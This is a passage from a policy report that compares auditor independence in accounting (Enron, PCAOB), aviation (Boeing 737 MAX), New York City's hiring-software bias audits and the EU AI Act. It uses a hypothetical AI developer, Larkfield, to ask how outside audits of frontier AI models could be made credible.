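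| Improper influence | Directors and officers may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to falsify the accounts. | Intimidation |
| Whistleblowers | A listed company may not punish employees for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders. Those who win a case can get their jobs back, with lost pay. | Retaliation |
| Public inspection | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers and inspects audit firms and can discipline them. | Careless or lenient audits |

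Under these rules, the client still pays the auditor, and a firm can keep the same client for decades as long as it changes the partners. Gujarat had already required the whole firm to leave after three years, with little visible benefit, so rotation is probably one of the weaker conditions when the client still picks the replacement.

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee. Enron already had an audit committee, so the reform depends on who the committee's members are. Enron paid one of its directors $493,914 for consulting in 2000. Two other directors had served as president of a cancer centre that received nearly $600,000 from Enron and its chairman over five years. The Act bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company, but gifts to a director's favourite institution are harder to police.

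The ban on improper influence covers more than its wording suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces it, says that conduct that could break the rule includes threatening to cancel other work and seeking a partner's removal from an audit because the partner objects to the company's accounting, which is close to what happened to Bass.

At Larkfield, the ban on self-review would stop a firm from auditing misuse filters it had built for Heron. The shortage of AI experts would make this rule harder to follow than it is in accounting. The cooling-off rule would also need widening. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts auditors who move into senior jobs at a client, while Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

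### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB is a nonprofit body that Congress created and the SEC supervises. It inspects firms with about 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose audits largely by risk and examine the work behind them. The most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

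*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
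| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Before the improvement, the Big Four's combined deficiency rate had more than doubled from 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. Across all the firms inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms do worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

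These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary audit falls short, because inspectors look for risky audits. The PCAOB (2026) also points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Gujarat's repeat checkers measured the smoke again, but PCAOB inspectors review what the auditor did, so they learn much more about whether the auditor was diligent than about whether the auditor was right.

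The rates also can't show how much Sarbanes-Oxley improved auditing, because nobody ran the same inspections before 2002. They do show that the law's independence rules are not enough to make audits thorough. BDO's auditors worked under all of those rules in 2023, and inspectors still faulted 25 of the 29 audits they examined.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, is sceptical of the latest fall in the Big Four's rate. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, about twice the published figure. The odds of such a large one-year drop happening by chance are about 1 in 14,000. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or, less probably, the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

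The law allows this to happen in private. A firm sees its draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board, then can ask the SEC for a further review, and both stages are confidential. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, and EY's came last. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, whose rate fell furthest. Kramer does not know whether they recused themselves, and concedes that the theory requires "piling one speculation on top of another".

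EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the profession's own association, treats the falling rates as a sign of meaningful progress. Some of the progress is probably real, because the 2024 improvement came out in March 2025, before the SEC replaced most of the board. Kramer's odds rule out luck only if inspectors picked similar audits in both years, so a change in selection could also explain the falling rates. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress is real, which is a serious defect in a body whose job is to tell the public how good auditors are.

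The PCAOB has also lost money and political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the PCAOB chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive, although the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's mission "remains crucial". Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop the requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. The PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It remains a large operation, however. In November 2026 its board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a five-year plan that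 includes an overhaul of inspections, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The budget still needs the SEC's consent.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to give such a body a budget that one supervisor cannot easily cut, and to publish any finding that its leaders overrule, along with their reasons.

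### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it meets the safety rules. The FAA lets large manufacturers do much of this work through an internal unit, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA decides which parts of the design to examine itself and which to leave to the unit. At Boeing, engineers known as authorized representatives review the analyses and test results for the delegated parts and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies. FAA staff supervise the unit, but Boeing pays and promotes the people in it.

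The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's report on its 18-month investigation, found that Boeing engineers had foreseen part of the problem in June 2016, when they asked whether pilots would struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues largely dismissed the concern or failed to address it properly. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the congressmen who led the inquiry, wrote that Boeing officials told the FAA at least twice that MCAS operated only far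 outside normal flight, so pilots' manuals and training did not need to cover it. MCAS activated within the normal range on both fatal flights.

A whistleblower gave the committee an internal survey from November 2016, at the height of the work on certifying the MAX. More than 520 members of Boeing's certification unit took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he pointed out that 97% understood the process for reporting such pressure. That is not very reassuring, because DeFazio and Larsen add that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

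The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS. Respondents also attributed some of the pressure not to bullying but to heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of acting for the FAA while serving as Boeing's technical experts. Still, the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on the unit, according to Claims Journal (2020).

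Boeing also influenced the FAA, whose managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report and its tone is prosecutorial, but it draws on some 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the case looks worse for anyone who relies on audits, because an honest auditor who applies inadequate criteria can pass a dangerous product.

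In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, also warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures, and recommended a temporary halt. By Pierson's account, when he said that the military would stop in such circumstances, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired early. The committee found no evidence that the problems he identified contributed to either crash, but his experience is relevant here because he could not get anyone to halt production despite his rank, expertise and direct knowledge.

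### Expertise and scale

Letting a manufacturer certify its own aircraft makes use of its engineers' expertise. An engineer who has spent years on a flight-control system knows where it is likely to fail, while a visiting inspector may not know which test result to ask for. The FAA also has far too much certification work for its own staff. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice "nearly universal in manufacturing". American air travel also became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated heavily.

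That safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, though better engines, training and accident investigation also helped. The defence is most convincing for routine work, such as checking seat fittings against a settled standard. It is much less convincing for new software that can take control of the aircraft from the pilot, because the standard itself needs judgement and a mistake can kill everyone on board. By the same reasoning, Larkfield's staff could check most of Heron's paperwork but could not decide whether its safeguards against biological misuse are good enough.

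Congress kept delegation and tried to protect the employees who do the certification work. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with members of a certification unit. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. Conflicting duties were one of the complaints in the 2016 survey. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit and assign its own specialists to advise them.

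The Act also set up a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit's management had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and about whom to furlough first. Laws against this kind of retaliation are hard to enforce because an engineer who gets a disappointing raise can seldom prove the reason, whereas a threat may leave a witness or an email.

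The FAA can also take back delegated powers. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it only let the company resume issuing some of them in September 2025. This sanction falls on the company that applied the pressure, so it may protect certifiers better than a fine on one supervisor.

### Outside but paid, inside but employed

Although Andersen was a separate firm with its own partners, it stood to lose $52 million a year if it displeased Enron. Boeing's representatives had easy access to the test data and the designers, but their careers depended on Boeing. Ignorance does not explain either failure very well, because Andersen had misgivings about Enron's accounts that it never took to the board, and Boeing's engineers had asked the right question about MCAS more than two years before the first crash. At both companies,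 people with doubts could raise them only with someone who had a reason to play them down.

So neither hiring an outside firm nor giving a trusted insider full access would be enough for Larkfield. The auditor would need to see what a Boeing representative sees, without having a career at Larkfield or a contract that Larkfield can end. That combination is also hard to achieve for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Larkfield's engineers could still do much of the work, including running the tests and explaining the results, provided that the auditor chose the tests, could watch them, and sent any bad finding straight to the certifier without asking Larkfield first.

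## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. Accounting and aviation had settled standards and experienced regulators when Andersen and Boeing failed, but the city had little of either for AI. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly figures on how their software treats applicants of different sexes and races. Few employers have published any, and some of the published figures could not have revealed a biased tool.

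### What the law requires

The law covers software that screens people for a job or a promotion. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), limits this to software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. The law applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software to rank applicants, and only one would need an audit.

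An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to fix or stop using a tool that does badly, although other discrimination laws still apply.

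DCWP's definition of an independent auditor guards well against self-review, because it excludes anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, auditors also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a financial interest in either. But there is no cooling-off period, so a vendor's employee who had no involvement with the tool could resign and audit it days later. The client can choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did, and the city has no system for accrediting auditors.

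### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. DCWP gives an example in which a tool chooses applicants for interview. These are three of its seven racial and ethnic groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
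| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Federal regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers have good reason to avoid a ratio below 0.8 because it could help someone sue them.

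The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. In DCWP's example, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. Only 17 of them applied and seven were selected, so one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because one selection can change a small group's ratio this much, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, audits often have no ratio for Indigenous applicants.

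If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Given enough applicants, a program that picked them at random would score close to 1.00, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. Auditors don't have to examine discrimination by age or disability, whether the tool is safe, whether the vendor keeps applicants' data secure, or who at the employer can decide to stop using it. The audit therefore covers part of one of the four domains.

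### Compliance

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

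The true rates could be higher or lower. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices employers sent by email. But the researchers drew their sample partly from companies they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. Most of the other companies had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

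The 95% of employers without a posted audit may not all have broken the law. Some might use no such software, or might have decided that their software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the people who replaced the software.

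The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, DCWP had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases are unproven, but the difference suggests that DCWP missed some it could have found by looking harder.

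### Scope, data and enforcement

The result is probably weak mainly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they have a financial reason to decide that it doesn't. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while an audit with a ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Unlike Gujarat's regulator, New York has no list of the employers its audit rule covers, so randomly assigning auditors there would reach only the employers that came forward.

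Employers that do come forward may not have the data an audit needs. Most rent their software from a vendor, and the law imposes no duty on vendors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, who described vendors refusing or delaying access to protect trade secrets. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of data "that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so. The interviewees had a commercial interest in better access, and many invitees did not take part. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also points out that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the software or what evidence they should collect. Stricter independence rules would not solve this problem, because an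 independent auditor with bad data can still reach a wrong answer.

Enforcement depends on complaints. To make a useful one, an applicant would have to know that software had screened the application, that the employer had relied on it enough for the law to apply, and that a proper audit was missing. DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in the period the Comptroller reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026). That number is a very poor measure of compliance, because the employers most clearly in breach tell applicants nothing.

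The city began to address enforcement in 2026. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities. A bill from May would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These steps may produce more investigations, but employers can still argue that their software falls outside the law.

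### Whether the audits lend unearned approval

Critics say audits like these can make a tool look fair without seriously examining it. The best evidence comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which covers all 116 audits, in 44 reports, that the team could find up to November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the findings.

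Some of the audits the researchers found were close to meaningless. In one, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group, no matter how the tool treats real people. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no report in which that auditor failed a tool. Only 16% of the reports used invented or simulated data.

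Missing data was much more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. DCWP's own example leaves out 250 such people. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 (170/640 divided by 412/797). If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves the published ratios uncertain.

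Even a narrow number, once published, lets people compare two companies' impact ratios and ask why one is lower, which they can't do with promises to hire fairly. The audits also contain many unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. In a smaller, earlier collection, Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one is below 0.8.

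Comparing audits is harder in practice than the reply suggests. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The rules also let employers pool their data, so an employer can post results that come mostly from other companies' applicants. Several reports on HireVue's tools, posted by different employers, seem to contain results from the same analyses. Some employers and auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erases the earlier figures.

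The criticism that these audits give unearned approval therefore applies much more to the verdicts than to the tables. If an auditor publishes the counts, including the number of applicants whose demographics are unknown, a careful reader can work out how little they prove. The reader cannot do this from a green light or the word "passed". New York set no pass mark but let auditors announce that a tool had passed, so each auditor could decide what passing meant. A certification scheme would need to set the criterion and the minimum data in advance, and to withhold a verdict when the data fell short.

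### Fairness in a top risk tier

Fairness may matter most in systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, or whom the police visit. European Union law imposes separate duties for many of these uses, while the American state laws on frontier AI focus on catastrophic risk. A top tier based on the harm a wrong decision can do, rather than on computing power, would include these systems. The impact ratio would be a poor test for some of them, however.

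In medicine, equal selection rates can be the wrong goal. Suppose 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones need a scan. A tool that refers 10% of each group has an impact ratio of 1.00 but misses at least half of the older patients who need a scan. In policing, being selected is usually the harm. If a tool flags 10% of one group and 2% of another, it leaves alone 90% and 98%. The ratio of those shares is 0.92, which is above four-fifths even though the tool flags the first group five times as often. An auditor would need to know how often the tool is wrong about each group, and New York City's law does not require that.

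Even with a better measure, auditors would face other obstacles. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of a system used by the student-finance agency DUO, lists common problems in the field: restricted data, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about fairness measures.

Larkfield's model, Heron, raises a different difficulty because it usually answers questions instead of selecting people. An auditor might compare how well it serves different people, as *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes for speakers of different dialects. Deciding whom the law covers would be easier than in New York, since there are few frontier developers and a regulator could list them. The law could also place the duty on Larkfield, which holds the model and the test records, instead of on customers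 who hold neither.

Complaints would be even less useful, however, because someone who is refused a loan may never learn that the bank's software runs on Heron. The bank's product would need its own fairness audit, and Larkfield would have to give the auditor enough access to tell whether a disparity came from Heron or from what the bank had built on it.

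## Audits and outside evaluation under European Union law

European Union law treats the bank's lending software separately from Heron, the model underneath it. The software is a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act, and its developer can certify it by checking its own work. Heron falls under the Act's rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a voluntary code calls for Larkfield to bring in outside evaluators. Only the largest online platforms and search engines have to pay for a full independent audit every year, under the separate Digital Services Act (DSA).

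### When a developer may assess itself

The AI Act counts two kinds of system as high-risk. Some are products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety parts of those products. The rest are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics (such as face recognition), education, jobs, credit, policing and the courts. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

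In some cases a notified body must carry out the assessment. This is an outside certifier that a national authority has vetted and reported to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for the uses in Annex III, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the current rules for products. Together they lead a developer through up to three questions:

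1. Is the AI part of a product under one of the listed safety laws? If so, the developer follows that law's procedure and adds the AI requirements to it. A notified body takes part if that law demands one. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement.
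2. If not, is it a biometric system? A developer that has fully applied the standards or specifications may choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body. If there are none, or it has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.
3. Is it any other use in Annex III? The developer assesses itself, and no notified body takes part.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants or scores people who want a loan | The developer |
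| Face recognition for a stadium, where the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer, or a notified body if the developer prefers |
| The same system, where no standards or specifications exist | A notified body that the developer chooses |
| Face recognition for the police, where no standards or specifications exist | A public authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside approval | A notified body for medical devices |

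Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the Act's three steps for self-assessment. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and verifies that the design process matches the documentation. The developer therefore assesses documentation it wrote itself, and it must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

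A European developer can decide that a system in Annex III poses too little risk to count as high-risk, but it must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can then ask to see that assessment. This is still stricter than New York's law, which lets employers decide privately that it does not cover their software.

None of this binds developers yet. The duties for uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products moved to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late standards and national governments' slow progress in setting up the authorities and the assessment system. The delay also prevented a rush on an outside assessment system that was not ready, because without standards every developer of a biometric system would have needed a notified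 body at once.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If a company launches its applicant-ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without any assessment until it makes a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The exemption makes sense for a machine that stays the same for years, but it gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline.

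### What a notified body has to be independent of

The European Commission's *Article 31* guards against auditors reviewing their own work more strictly than most rules do. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not sell consulting services that could compromise its judgement.

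The rules on money are much looser. Article 31 requires notified bodies to have procedures that protect their impartiality, but it does not limit how much of their income can come from one client or how long they can keep that client. For most systems that need a notified body, the developer chooses and pays it. The body's staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authorities that supervise the body or where the law requires disclosure. An assessor with a serious doubt can therefore report it to those authorities but cannot take it to the press.

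A notified body can follow its procedures and still miss a fraud, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced each visit in advance and did not test the implants or look through PIP's business records. French regulators stopped sales in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

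TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

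The AI Act lets a notified body examine the training data, run its own tests if it doubts the developer's and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. It also requires periodic audits after approval, but it does not say that any of them must be unannounced. This is a gap because PIP could prepare for a visit, and an AI developer could just as easily show an assessor a cleaner version of its model than the one it sells. The Gujarat experiment relied on repeat readings that the auditors did not know would be taken.

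The 2026 amendments take the choice of assessor away from the developers of a few systems. Suppose Larkfield builds its own face-recognition service on Heron and needs an outside assessment. The Commission is then responsible for the assessment and must entrust it to a notified body, which the Commission can dismiss immediately for poor work. Larkfield still pays the body directly, but it can't reward leniency with another contract. No other part of the Act is as close to the Gujarat reform, but this one covers very little, because most high-risk uses need no notified body and product safety laws govern most of the others.

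### What counts as systemic risk

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as danger that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take just under 12 days to do that many.

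In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, written by independent experts it had appointed. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting said they wrote it for about five to fifteen companies, in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. An outside evaluation that makes sense for Heron might be hard to justify for the two-hundredth model to pass the threshold.

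Developers that sign the chapter commit to assessing four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter touches on all four domains of a broad audit, but its requirement for outside evaluators is much firmer in one of them.

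| Domain | What signatories commit to | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test the model for each systemic risk and reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Fairness | Consider discrimination when looking for risks beyond the four | Independent evaluators, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Security | Protect the model against thieves and disloyal insiders | Independent reviewers, if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
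| Governance | Give named people responsibility for risk, and the resources to manage it | External assurance, "as appropriate" |

Even on safety, the outsiders carry out evaluations rather than an audit, so Larkfield does not have to have them check whether it followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. Larkfield reviews that itself at least once a year. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, so a regulator can at least read its reasons for releasing the model.

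### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The code sets a high standard for independence. An evaluator may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. But the code does not specify when an ordinary fee becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that earns half its income from the developer would probably fail this standard, but one that earns a tenth might not.

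Evaluators are supposed to get much better access than the public. Where appropriate, this includes Heron's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can measure what Heron can do as well as what it refuses to do. They also need enough time, computing power and engineering help. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Larkfield may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or Heron's answers without permission, because a developer that has seen the test could train the model to pass it.

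A developer does not need outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose Larkfield releases Heron Mini, a cheaper model that scores no higher than Heron on quick tests of general ability and of the relevant dangerous skill. If Larkfield foresees no materially different way for Heron Mini to cause harm, and has no other reason to think it riskier, outsiders need not test it. That seems reasonable if outside evaluators have already tested Heron. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared can also be the comparison, even if no outsider examined it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption should matter less at the frontier, where each new flagship usually outperforms the last.

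The other exception is for developers that can't find an evaluator. Larkfield must start looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. If it still fails to appoint one, it may release Heron without an outside evaluation. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify itself to the AI Office.

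In March 2025, while the experts were still drafting the code, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, recommended nearly the same exception, with a four-week search. They wanted outside assessment to be the default and thought a firm rule would persuade new evaluators to enter the market. But they also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The code lets the developer judge who is adequately qualified, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny could insist on rare credentials or on confidentiality terms that good evaluators won't accept. The AI Office could challenge such an excuse, and would probably find that easier if it kept its own list of capable evaluators.

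After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the least restricted version. The developer publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" because of what they test or publish. In return, the evaluators may not, among other things, deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or misuse personal data, and they must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would make an attack easier.

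The promise not to retaliate legally or technically should stop Larkfield from suing an evaluator or closing its account over an embarrassing paper. It does not clearly stop Larkfield from refusing to hire the evaluator again, which is neither kind of retaliation. The promise also appears only in the commitments on monitoring after release, and not in those on testing before release, when a bad result could delay a launch and hurt the company most.

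### Who has signed and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that probably have no model above the threshold. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

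According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code of practice must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it complies. The Act requires tests of models with systemic risk but does not require outsiders to run them. Meta, which did not sign, can therefore argue that good internal testing is enough, while OpenAI, which did, has committed to more. Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines in return. That gives companies a reason to sign, but it would serve the public poorly if the AI Office looked less closely at signatories that used the code's exceptions.

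The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

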